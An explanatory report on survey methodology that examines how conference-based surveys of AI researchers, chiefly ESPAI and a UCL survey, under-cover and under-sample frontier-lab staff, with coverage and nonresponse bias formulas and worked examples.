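# Frontier-lab and industry staff in conference-based surveys of AI researchers

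## What these surveys are and whom they are taken to speak for

Research groups survey people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about when they expect machines to match human abilities, how dangerous such machines might be, or what companies and governments should do about them. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so most of these groups collect the names of people who published papers at a few large conferences, such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), look up their email addresses and send them a questionnaire. The best-known of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, has run four times since 2016.

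A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, now build the most capable AI models. Do the people who build those models see timelines and risks differently from other researchers, and if so, could we detect that difference by surveying conference authors?

Frontier-lab researchers may hold different views from academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Most of those at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to this through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One interviewee attributed the difference to seeing progress first-hand inside a lab, others said that believers tend to leave academia for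 the labs, and skeptics pointed out that companies answerable to investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

The interviews can't show how large the divide is or whether it holds across the field. Only seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier lab at the time. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and contacts from a training program in AI safety research. Measuring the divide would require asking many people on both sides the same questions, which is roughly what a large survey of conference authors appears to offer.

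### The main surveys

The first ESPAI went to authors from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Its central question, which has stayed nearly the same since, was when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this date moved only to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in 2023. Between those last two rounds, AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the wider list probably doesn't explain the 13-year shift.

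Other groups used the method to study other subjects. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked conference authors whom they trusted to shape AI and which military uses they opposed. At University College London (UCL), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked about hopes and worries and compared the answers with those of the British public. They drew their sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without peer review, partly because people in firms also use it. Still, 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the other 23% worked in industry or government.

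O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss two surveys that appeared in 2025. One covered members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The other, by the American polling organization Pew Research Center, compared "AI experts" with the public. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 was more specialized, covering researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

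| Survey | When people answered | Where the names came from | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018, plus participants in ESPAI 2016 | 524 |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Researchers in natural language processing | 480 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
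| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 |
| Pew Research Center | 2024 | Authors and presenters at AI conferences who live in the United States | 1,013 |
| AAAI | Published 2025 | Members of the society | 475 |

The table omits the 2024 round of ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran but does not seem to have published results from by early December 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the forecasting literature, still relied on the 2023 figures. The newest available ESPAI answers are therefore more than three years old.

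### How a survey can miss people

Survey researchers have standard names for the ways in which answers can fail to represent the people they are supposed to describe.

The *target population* is everyone a study sets out to describe, which for O'Donovan and colleagues was AI researchers worldwide. The *sampling frame* is the list from which a study draws the people it invites. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they compiled one of 165,226 authors and wrote to a random 99,516 of them.

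*Coverage error* arises because some of the target population is not on that list. An engineer who trains models at a frontier lab but has never put her name to a paper will not get an ESPAI invitation, even if she would have answered one. For an average, the error equals the share of the target population missing from the list multiplied by the gap between their average answer and that of the people on it. Both can vary with the target, so a list can be quite good for describing the whole field but poor for describing one part of it. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of all AI researchers are missing, and that they expect some milestone ten years sooner than the rest. The average among people on the list is then one year too late, which is tolerable. If the target is instead frontier-lab staff, and half of them are missing with the same ten-year gap, the error is five years.

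*Unit nonresponse* means that an invited person does not take the survey. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and most never answered. *Item nonresponse* means that someone takes the survey but skips a question. In the same survey, the most-skipped regular question was about when the job of "AI researcher" could be automated, and about one in ten of the people who saw it left it blank.

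*Self-selection* occurs when people decide whether to take part for reasons related to the answers they would give. Grace reports that a handful of people wrote to make sure their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. She also knows of a few researchers who did not take part because of their opinions. These effects work in opposite directions, and the net effect is hard to guess from anecdotes.

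A *subgroup* is a set of respondents whom researchers analyze separately. In all three published rounds of ESPAI, for instance, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

Coverage error and unit nonresponse both leave a survey without somebody's answer, but they need largely different remedies. AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders, which may well persuade a busy professor who ignored the first email but does not help reach an engineer who was never on the list.

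### Four groups that often pass for one

People who cite these surveys tend to move between four groups as if they were the same.

*Conference authors* have a name on a paper at a given venue in a given year, which makes them the easiest group to define. *AI researchers* are a larger and vaguer group whose boundaries depend on who defines it. O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI's effects, and 32 of their respondents said their job did not involve AI at all. *Industry researchers* do their research at a company of any kind. *Frontier-lab technical staff* are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test models at the few companies with the most capable models. Much of their work is engineering that never becomes a paper.

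The groups overlap, but none is an exact proxy for another. A doctoral student who spends a summer as an intern at a frontier lab and publishes the resulting paper at NeurIPS is a conference author, an AI researcher and, for three months, arguably frontier-lab staff. By the time a survey reaches her, she may be back at her university and will then correctly describe herself as an academic. A lab engineer who never publishes may know more about how a new model was built than almost anyone outside the company, yet he is not a conference author and might not call himself a researcher. A machine learning specialist at a bank or carmaker that trains no large models is recorded as an industry respondent if she publishes, although she may have no closer a view of frontier models than a professor does.

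This last case causes the most trouble for anyone who uses answers from "industry" to infer what frontier-lab staff think. Field and colleagues separated the categories. Their participants were seven people at frontier labs, four who used to work at one, nine academics, two people at nonprofits, and three elsewhere in industry (two at big technology companies and one startup founder). Current lab staff leaned toward seeing a clear path to automated AI research, the nonprofit and other industry participants mostly saw major obstacles, and the former lab staff were mixed. A survey with a single "industry" category would have combined the seven current lab staff with the three others in industry and reported an average that fits neither group very well. Three people can't establish what the rest of industry thinks, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that staff at other companies share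 the outlook of frontier-lab staff.

### Which companies count as frontier labs

There is no agreed list of "frontier labs". Field and colleagues use the term to mean five companies, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This leaves out every Chinese developer, which is defensible for a set of interviews about a divide between Silicon Valley and academia, but much less so for a claim about frontier AI in general.

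*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development, presents its 1,386 signatories as employees of "frontier AI companies". They include the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, neither of which is among Field and colleagues' five companies. Several others list their employer only as Google. The statement apparently counts researchers at Google but outside DeepMind as frontier-company employees, while the definition in the interview study would more naturally place them with the big technology companies.

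The two also cover different jobs. Field and colleagues spoke only to research scientists at the labs, while the statement was open to employees more broadly, including a chief strategy officer and a head of public benefit. Two figures for "frontier-lab staff" may therefore differ only because one covers more companies or more kinds of work. Any such figure should be reported with the companies and roles it covers.

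### From authors to "the field"

Grace and colleagues carefully identify their respondents, as "AI authors" in the title and as researchers who had published in top-tier venues in the abstract. Others who cite the results are less precise. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion piece critical of the survey, calls it a "poll of the field". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* classes it as an expert survey and attributes the 2047 date to "AI researchers". The same shorthand appears in coverage of newer work, such as Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which reported on a survey in which more than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A reader could easily conclude that these surveys represent the people building frontier AI in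 proportion to their numbers.

The loose label does no harm for some purposes. Grace argues that ESPAI is useful partly because it disproves the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. A few hundred worried authors are enough to refute that idea, regardless of which lab engineers were left off the list.

Other uses require more of the sample, and they involve reading a survey in one of two ways. The first is as an opinion poll of a profession. O'Donovan and colleagues take this approach, asking whether technology companies' priorities represent what AI researchers think. In such a poll every researcher counts once. Frontier-lab staff are a minority of the profession, so missing some of them changes the overall result only a little.

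The other way is to treat the answers as expert testimony about what is coming. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged access to the relevant knowledge. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting. Even if the answers are used this way, ESPAI's questions about specific tasks concern what a few companies could do, because they define a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". Most conference authors have to answer from the outside, using published papers and released products. Lab staff can also draw on their employers' unreleased models, and 17 of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the most capable research systems to be kept increasingly private.

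Anyone who reads the surveys as testimony has a particular interest in hearing from frontier-lab staff, and needs to know how many of them had a chance to respond. Their inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good forecasts, though, and they may have a financial stake in the answer.

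## Who is on the author lists and who is missing

Someone at a frontier lab can receive an ESPAI invitation only if they do work that can become a paper, their employer lets them publish it, one of a few venues accepts it in one particular year, and the survey team can find their email address. AI Impacts kept a careful count of the addresses, but nobody seems to have counted the people excluded at the earlier steps. Those steps probably exclude more frontier-lab staff than missing addresses do.

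### From a job to an email address

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from the six venues' 2022 publications. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people (92%) by searching the same papers, other AI publications and other sources. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

The search therefore lost about 3,300 people, or 15% of the names. That is a decent result for a field without a directory, but the lost names are probably not a random sample. An address printed on a paper usually stops working after its owner changes jobs, so people who had recently moved are probably overrepresented among the bounced addresses. Grace and colleagues don't break down the lost names by employer, so readers can't check whether the search lost more people in companies than in universities.

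Some addresses also keep accepting mail that nobody reads. If an invitation goes to a former student's old university inbox, the survey team records a working address and no reply. This looks like unit nonresponse, although the person never saw the invitation.

Training a large model takes a lot of work that conference reviewers would not consider research, such as cleaning data, writing internal tools and keeping thousands of chips running together for weeks. The people who do this work may be listed as contributors to a company's technical report on a new model, sometimes alongside hundreds of others. ESPAI doesn't invite them on that basis, because the report wasn't published at one of the six venues.

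Researchers who do have a publishable result need their employer's permission to publish it. Even a delay can keep them off the list. If a company holds a paper back for six months, the paper may miss one year's conferences and appear at the next year's, and ESPAI 2023 took authors from a single year. Rules that depend on the topic would distort the list more. If a lab let its staff publish on theory or safety but not on how it trains its main models, the list would include many people from that lab but still miss those who work most closely on the models.

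NeurIPS and ICML each rejected roughly three quarters of submitted papers in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575, and ICML accepted 3,260 of 12,107, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics. Academics need publications for their careers and will often revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere. An engineer at a company has less to gain from a second attempt, so rejection probably removes more company staff from the author lists than the acceptance rates alone would imply.

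Even a regular author can be missed, because eligibility depends on publishing in a particular year. Someone with papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2023 but nothing in 2022 was not eligible for the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey used 2021 authors, but only a random half of them were contacted because another survey was using the other half. Random halving reduces precision but doesn't skew the list, since a lab researcher was as likely as a professor to be in the contacted half.

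### People move before the invitation arrives

AI Impacts sent its invitations in October 2023, about 10 to 21 months after the papers came out, and the research behind them was older. The gap was wider in the UCL survey, where some authors on the list O'Donovan and colleagues compiled had published more than four years before the invitation.

AI researchers change employers often enough for this to matter. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and then worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, including 41 at companies, many of whom had moved from universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions go on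 to industry. Both figures describe elite groups, and neither gives a rate for the shorter gap in ESPAI, but it is fairly clear that researchers are moving toward industry.

The lag can improve coverage or reduce it. A doctoral student might publish at ICML in 2022 and join OpenAI the following spring. Her paper lists her university affiliation, but if the survey team has a working address for her, the list now includes a member of OpenAI's technical staff, whether or not OpenAI lets her publish. If her student address has expired and nobody finds the new one, she drops off the list. Anyone counting affiliations from papers would still count a researcher who left DeepMind to found a startup as a DeepMind author.

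A survey's claims are usually about where people work when they answer, but affiliations on papers show where they worked when they wrote. More people seem to move from universities to companies than the reverse, so an author list probably includes somewhat more current lab staff than the affiliations suggest.

### How much of the list is frontier-lab staff

Grace and colleagues don't report how many of their 18,459 addresses belonged to people at frontier labs, or even in industry. Any estimate has to rely on other counts of conference authors, which differ greatly in what they measure.

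*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65% of the natural language processing papers it covers had at least one author from industry, but only 2.68% were written entirely by people in industry. A survey list consists of people, so the share of papers with an industry author is the wrong measure of industry's share of the list, and it will nearly always be too high. If every paper had five authors, for example, the industry share of all authorships (one person's name on one paper) could be anywhere from 8% to 23%, because a paper with both kinds of author would have between one and four from industry.

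Other counts have different flaws. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, count each institution once per paper, so a paper with ten Google authors adds as much to Google's total as a paper with one. They also note that many leading authors now hold both an academic post and a position at a major AI lab. The count includes these people under both employers, while a survey that allows only one answer records only the one they choose.

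Missing affiliations add another error, because counts that drop unclassified papers will understate industry's part. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) tracks a monthly index of how often academics and companies write arXiv papers together. Assigning initially unclassified papers to categories, using a hand-checked sample, raised the index by about 0.08 to 0.15, to between 0.33 and 0.47, because a fair number of them turned out to be joint work with companies.

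Company counts may also depend on the choice of venues. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which takes affiliations from the PDF files of conference papers, counts 544 papers from Alibaba and 57 from Google, but Google says it had over 175 at a single NeurIPS. The discrepancy could come from the conferences covered, the type of paper counted or errors in reading the files. One such ranking is therefore not a reliable measure of a company's importance in the field.

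The most usable numbers for individual companies at NeurIPS and ICML come from the companies' own announcements and from Paper Copilot's tallies of the affiliations authors give. The announcements are Meta AI's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) and Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) and *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). The tallies are in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview* and *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) gives the total for NeurIPS 2022 as 2,671 papers.

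| Company, as labeled | Venue | Unit | Count | Rough share | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | NeurIPS 2022 | Papers | Over 50 | 2% of papers | Meta AI |
| Google | ICML 2025 | Papers | Over 140 | 4% of papers | Google Research |
| Google | NeurIPS 2025 | Papers | Over 175 | 3% of papers | Google Research |
| Google | ICML 2022 | Author affiliations | 242 | 4–5% of authorships | Paper Copilot |
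| DeepMind | ICML 2022 | Author affiliations | 133 | 2–3% of authorships | Paper Copilot |
| Google | NeurIPS 2025 | Author affiliations | 550 | 2% of authorships | Paper Copilot |

The shares of authorships are approximate. The ICML 2022 shares are based on an assumed four or five authors for each of the 1,233 accepted papers. For NeurIPS 2025, the denominator is the 26,167 entries that Paper Copilot lists for the eight countries with the most authors, so the true share is slightly lower. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) lists 25,677 authors for the same conference, which gives nearly the same share.

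OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are missing from the table because none is among the largest affiliations at either conference. The eighth-largest affiliation at NeurIPS 2025 had 439 entries, so no lower-ranked company can have had more under a single label. If Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had each had 439, they and Google together would have made up about 9% of authorships. The real figure is very likely well below this, since it is very unlikely that all four came so close to 439.

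The ICML 2022 figures are more relevant to the ESPAI 2023 list, because that conference was one of the six venues used. DeepMind accounted for 2–3% of authorships there, and Google as a whole, including DeepMind, for 6–8%. Meta might add another one or two percentage points. The share could have been lower at the other venues, but counting people who joined a lab after publishing would raise it. Frontier-lab staff plausibly made up between 2% and 10% of the list, or roughly 370 to 1,850 of the 18,459 working addresses.

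Much of this range comes from how lab staff are defined. The figure should be near the bottom if only DeepMind is counted within Google, and nearer the top if all Google researchers are. Counting authorships also overstates the number of people when the same person has several papers, and it is unclear whether this is more common among lab staff or academics.

### Permission to publish and the size of the labs

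The estimate covers only lab staff who are on the list. Working out how many are missing would also require the number of technical staff at the labs and a rough idea of how many of them are allowed to publish. Neither ESPAI nor the UCL survey compares its list with a headcount. A company's total number of employees would be a poor substitute because it includes sales, legal and office staff. It also leaves open whether engineers who build products on top of a model should count as building the model.

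Restrictions on publishing are just as hard to measure from outside. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI research as becoming "rapidly privatised" around the time of their survey in 2024. The number of papers a company publishes is weak evidence of such restrictions. Google had over 140 papers at ICML 2025, and over 130 a year later, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026). Both figures are rounded down, so the difference is too small to mean anything. The Carnegie Endowment found a bigger change at NeurIPS, where Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University was in 2025. Tighter publishing rules at Google could have contributed, but the rapid growth of Chinese research could have changed the ranking even if Google had published as freely as before.

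Accepted papers don't show what a company held back. A lab could present 130 papers and release nothing about its newest model. The useful figure for measuring survey coverage would be the share of the labs' technical staff who had published at a listed venue in the relevant year. Only the labs could supply this figure, since it would have to be counted from their own staff lists.

### What the missing people do to an average

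The rule for coverage error, the missing share times the gap in average answers, can be written as a short formula. Let *u* be the share of the target population that is not on the list, *C* the average answer among those who are on it, and *U* the average among those who are not. The average for the whole target population is then

(1 − *u*) × *C* + *u* × *U*

and the amount by which the list's average differs from it is

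**bias = *u* × (*C* − *U*)**

The formula assumes that everyone on the list answers, so it isolates what the list does from what nonresponse adds later.

For example, suppose the target is frontier-lab technical staff. If the labs employ 5,000 such people and 900 of them are on the list, which is near the middle of the range above, the uncovered share is 4,100 divided by 5,000, or 0.82. If the 900 expect some milestone in 12 years on average and the other 4,100 expect it in 8, the bias is 0.82 × (12 − 8), or about 3.3 years. A survey of the list would put the labs' average at 12 years when the true figure is 8.7.

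The 5,000 is invented, and so are the forecasts, but the example can show which of the unknowns matter most.

| Lab staff on the list | Uncovered share if labs employ 5,000 | Bias with a gap of 4 years | Bias with a gap of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 93% | 3.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 900 | 82% | 3.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,850 | 63% | 2.5 years | 0.6 years |

The highest estimate of lab staff on the list is five times the lowest, but using it reduces the bias by only about a third. Assuming 10,000 staff instead of 5,000 would raise the uncovered share to between 82% and 96%. As long as the labs employ several times as many technical people as the list contains, the bias will be nearly as large as the gap, and better headcounts would not change that much.

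The gap between the forecasts of covered and uncovered people matters more, and the list contains no direct evidence about it. Staff who work on unreleased models and may not publish might expect faster progress than their publishing colleagues, because they see results earlier. Engineers who mostly fix failed training runs might expect slower progress. If the uncovered staff in the example expected the milestone in 15 years instead of eight, the bias would be about 2.5 years in the other direction. If the two groups agreed, there would be no bias, however many people were missing.

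This is also why adding more authors to the list doesn't necessarily help. If a survey doubled its invitations by including more conferences, but nearly all the additional authors were at universities, *u* for frontier-lab staff would stay almost the same.

### What a wider list can test

AI Impacts has a reasonable case for how it builds its list. In its FAQ, it points out that it writes to every author it can contact from a fixed set of venues, so the organizers cannot decide who counts as an expert. A hand-picked panel could include more people from frontier labs, but readers would have to trust whoever picked them.

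The expansion from two venues to six in 2023 also let Grace and colleagues check whether the choice of venues had affected the answers. They compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (1,895) with those who had published only at one of the four added venues (1,375). Both counts include some people who opened the survey and answered nothing. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months, and their dates for most of the individual tasks and jobs differed by about half a year or less.

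There were a few exceptions. The groups differed by 4.5 years on when AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games, and by 6.3 years on when every human occupation could be automated. The second difference is small relative to the combined forecast for that milestone, which was 93 years away. Overall, the check suggests that answers don't depend much on whether an author publishes at a top machine learning conference or at a broader one like AAAI or IJCAI ("tier 1.5" in the FAQ).

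Widening the list of venues once made little difference, but this doesn't show that including people who publish nowhere would also make little difference. Everyone in the comparison had published at one of the six venues in 2022. In the formula, both groups belong to the covered population, so comparing them gives information about variation within *C* and none about *U*. Researchers added through AAAI or IJCAI may differ from NeurIPS authors in their topics or the standing of their venues. The missing lab staff differ in that their work is secret or is engineering that nobody writes up, and adding more venues doesn't vary either of those things.

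The check would be more reassuring if many respondents from the added venues had the same kind of job as the missing staff and answered like everyone else. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison.

O'Donovan and colleagues broadened their list by drawing on 43,325 articles from four sections of arXiv (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) and including every author. An earlier survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues used Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and contacted only the corresponding authors.

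This list is more likely than ESPAI's to include frontier-lab staff, because it doesn't require papers to pass conference review and its four-year window catches people who publish only occasionally. A company's technical report with several hundred contributors could add all of them to the list if the company posts it to one of the four sections, while ESPAI would get none of them from that report. Their addresses may be hard to find, though, since such a report may print only a general contact address.

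In its FAQ, AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey for selecting its population in a way that was "not transparent". The March 2026 version of the UCL paper gives the arXiv sections and dates, which seems to answer at least that part of the complaint. A more serious limitation is that arXiv, like NeurIPS, omits staff whose employers keep all their work internal. The wider arXiv list also goes out of date. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* found that monthly AI papers on arXiv rose from roughly 1,000 in early 2021 to over 4,000 by mid-2025, so a list that ends in February 2024 soon lacks many newcomers. People listed for its oldest papers have also had years to change jobs.

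Those old entries may be the most interesting part of the list, though, because they include people who published as students in 2020 or 2021, then joined a frontier lab and have published nothing since. An author list that covers only the latest year would miss them. Surveyors who could still reach these people could ask where they now work and whether they are free to publish, then compare them with lab colleagues who do publish. They would be an imperfect stand-in for engineers who have never written a paper, but the comparison would provide more information about *U* than adding another conference does.

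## Who answers the invitation

In October 2023, AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses for conference authors and received answers from 2,778 of them. This nonresponse adds to the loss of lab staff who were never on the list. Nonresponse is easier to study than omission from the list, because the survey team had the nonrespondents' names and could look some of them up.

### What counts as a response

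A response rate is the number of people who responded divided by the number invited. Survey teams have some choice in how they count both groups, and their methods differ.

For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it. The team analyzed the 4,260 completed questionnaires whose respondents had clicked "yes" on a consent form. Their paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. The AI Impacts FAQ gives a rate of 4% for the same survey, counting only the questionnaires analyzed.

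The UCL paper labels its figure "RR6", one of six standard response rates defined by the American Association for Public Opinion Research. RR6 counts partly completed questionnaires as responses, but not break-offs, where people give up so early that they count as nonrespondents. Treating all 7,595 starts as responses therefore makes the generous assumption that nobody broke off.

ESPAI's 15% response rate is based on a definition between the two. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question, which left out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. It also removed the 1,607 failed addresses from the denominator. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many of their emails bounced, so a fair comparison requires dividing by all invitations in both surveys.

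| Who counts | ESPAI 2023 | Share of 20,066 invitations | UCL survey | Share of 99,516 invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened or started it | 3,270 | 16.3% | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 13.2% | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 | 13.8% | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Counting only people who finished the survey, ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times the UCL survey's. The gap looks larger in AI Impacts' comparison of 15% with 4%, and smaller if 15% is compared with 7.6%. The UCL team offered no payment and sent two reminders, while AI Impacts offered $50, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The UCL list also had older entries. Any of these could explain the difference.

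Other surveys of AI researchers have had response rates in a similar range. Grace and colleagues report 17% for ESPAI 2022, 20% for Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey (524 of 2,652 people), and 5% for the NLP Community Metasurvey (327 of the 6,323 researchers in its target population). The Metasurvey's other 153 respondents were presumably outside that population. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI professionals and safety researchers, got answers from 10% of the 1,090 people its author emailed.

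Grace and colleagues compare ESPAI's 15% response rate with Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26%. Larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and the analysis would predict about 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people. ESPAI's rate was slightly higher than that, although the benchmark is more than twenty years old.

The number of respondents alone is weak evidence of how well a survey did. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports AI Impacts' results from the 2024 round of ESPAI, which had 43% fewer respondents than the 2023 round. We can't tell from the count whether AI Impacts invited fewer people or a smaller share of them replied.

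### Comparing responders with non-responders

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to guess each person's gender, region, citation count and PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

The largest difference was in industry employment. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders. Because this figure compares responders with non-responders rather than with everyone invited, it has to be converted to give the industry response rate relative to the overall rate.

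Suppose that 25% of the 15,681 non-responders worked in industry, which is 3,920 people. Industry would then make up 61% of 25%, or 15.25%, of the 2,778 responders, which is 424 people. The response rate in industry would be 424 out of 4,344, or 9.8%. The assumed 25% makes no difference to this result, because a different share changes both counts in proportion. In general, if *r* is the overall response rate and *k* is the ratio of industry's share among responders to its share among non-responders, then

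**industry response rate ÷ overall response rate = *k* ÷ (*kr* + 1 − *r*)**

With *k* at 0.61 and *r* at 0.15, people in industry responded at about 65% of the overall rate, or roughly 10% compared with 15%. The rate for everyone else does depend on industry's share of the list, and is about 17% in the example.

Grace and colleagues report some of the other differences relative to non-responders and others relative to the overall rate. The last column below puts them all on the same scale.

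| Group | Reported figure | Compared with | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61% | Non-responders | About 10% |
| Women | 66% | Non-responders | About 10.5% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Overall response rate | About 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | Overall response rate | About 13% |

They give no figure for PhD start year, so responders and non-responders probably differed little in that respect.

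Senior researchers at companies may have been especially unlikely to respond. If working in industry and having many citations each lowered the response rate independently, about 7% of researchers with both characteristics would have responded. But the two may well overlap, and the paper doesn't report a response rate for researchers with both.

### How precise the check is

Grace and colleagues don't say how many people in each sample worked in industry, so calculating a margin of error for the 61% requires an assumption about industry's share. The table gives 95% intervals for three assumed shares. These intervals reflect only chance variation in who was selected for the two samples.

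| Assumed industry share of non-responders | Industry workers among the 369 responders | Range for the 61% ratio | Range for the industry response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 34 | 42–89% | 7–14% |
| 25% | 56 | 46–81% | 8–12% |
| 35% | 79 | 49–76% | 8–12% |

Every range for the ratio stays below 100%, so it is fairly safe to say that people in industry responded less often, but how much less is uncertain. The industry gap was also the largest difference the team found, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large.

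The result for women is less certain. They made up about one in ten of each group, so the 66% is based on about 24 women among the responders. Its range is about 42% to 104%, so women and men may have responded equally often.

Mistakes in classifying people add to the uncertainty. If the team misjudged people's employers equally often in both samples, the reported gap would be smaller than the true one. Mistakes could also be more common among non-responders. For example, someone who left a university for a company without updating their web page might have missed the invitation because they no longer read their university email, and the team would wrongly count them as an academic.

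Grace and colleagues compared industry with academia but did not separate out frontier labs. Their industry figure is compatible with very different response rates at the labs. If lab staff made up a fifth of the industry people on the list, a 10% rate for industry as a whole could come from 2% at the labs and 12% at other companies, or from 20% at the labs and 7.5% elsewhere.

If lab staff responded at the same rate as the rest of industry, the 370 to 1,850 of them plausibly on the list would have produced about 36 to 180 responses. The existing samples are too small to show whether they did. If lab staff were 5% of the list, the samples would include about 30 of them among the 589 non-responders and perhaps a dozen among the 369 responders. AI Impacts could instead search its whole list for people at a few named companies and count how many responded, if its privacy rules allow it.

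### When nonresponse changes the answer

A low response rate biases a survey's results only when people's willingness to respond is related to what they would say. If 15% of authors answered for reasons unrelated to their views, the average would be about right, just less precise than with more answers.

Survey researchers express this in a formula. Let *p* be a person's propensity to respond, meaning the chance that they would answer if invited, and let *y* be the answer they would give. The bias in the average answer is then approximately

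**bias ≈ covariance of *p* and *y* ÷ average *p***

The covariance is the average of a product calculated for each person on the list: their propensity minus the average propensity, times their answer minus the average answer. It is positive when people with higher answers are more likely to respond, negative when they are less likely, and zero when propensity and answer have no linear relation.

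For example, suppose that industry makes up 20% of the list and responds at 9.8%, while everyone else responds at 16.4%, and that people in industry expect a milestone in 12 years on average, while everyone else expects it in 17. The covariance between response rate and forecast is then 0.053, and dividing it by the overall response rate of 0.15 gives a bias of 0.35 years, so the survey would put the milestone about four months too late. The five-year gap is invented, but even a gap of that size has little effect on the overall average.

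Grace and colleagues did find a gap by region, which allows a similar calculation. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and they were 39% of the people whose forecasts the paper breaks down by region. If they responded at 84% of the overall rate, they would make up about 46% of the people invited, and the survey's average date would be roughly ten months too late. This is approximate because the paper gives the 84% for people in Asia, who are a somewhat different group from people who studied there.

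The average propensity is in the denominator, so a given covariance produces more bias when few people respond. But the covariance can't be inferred from the response rate alone. In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 59 studies of nonresponse and found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias. The bias varied a great deal between questions in the same survey, which fits the formula because each question has its own *y*.

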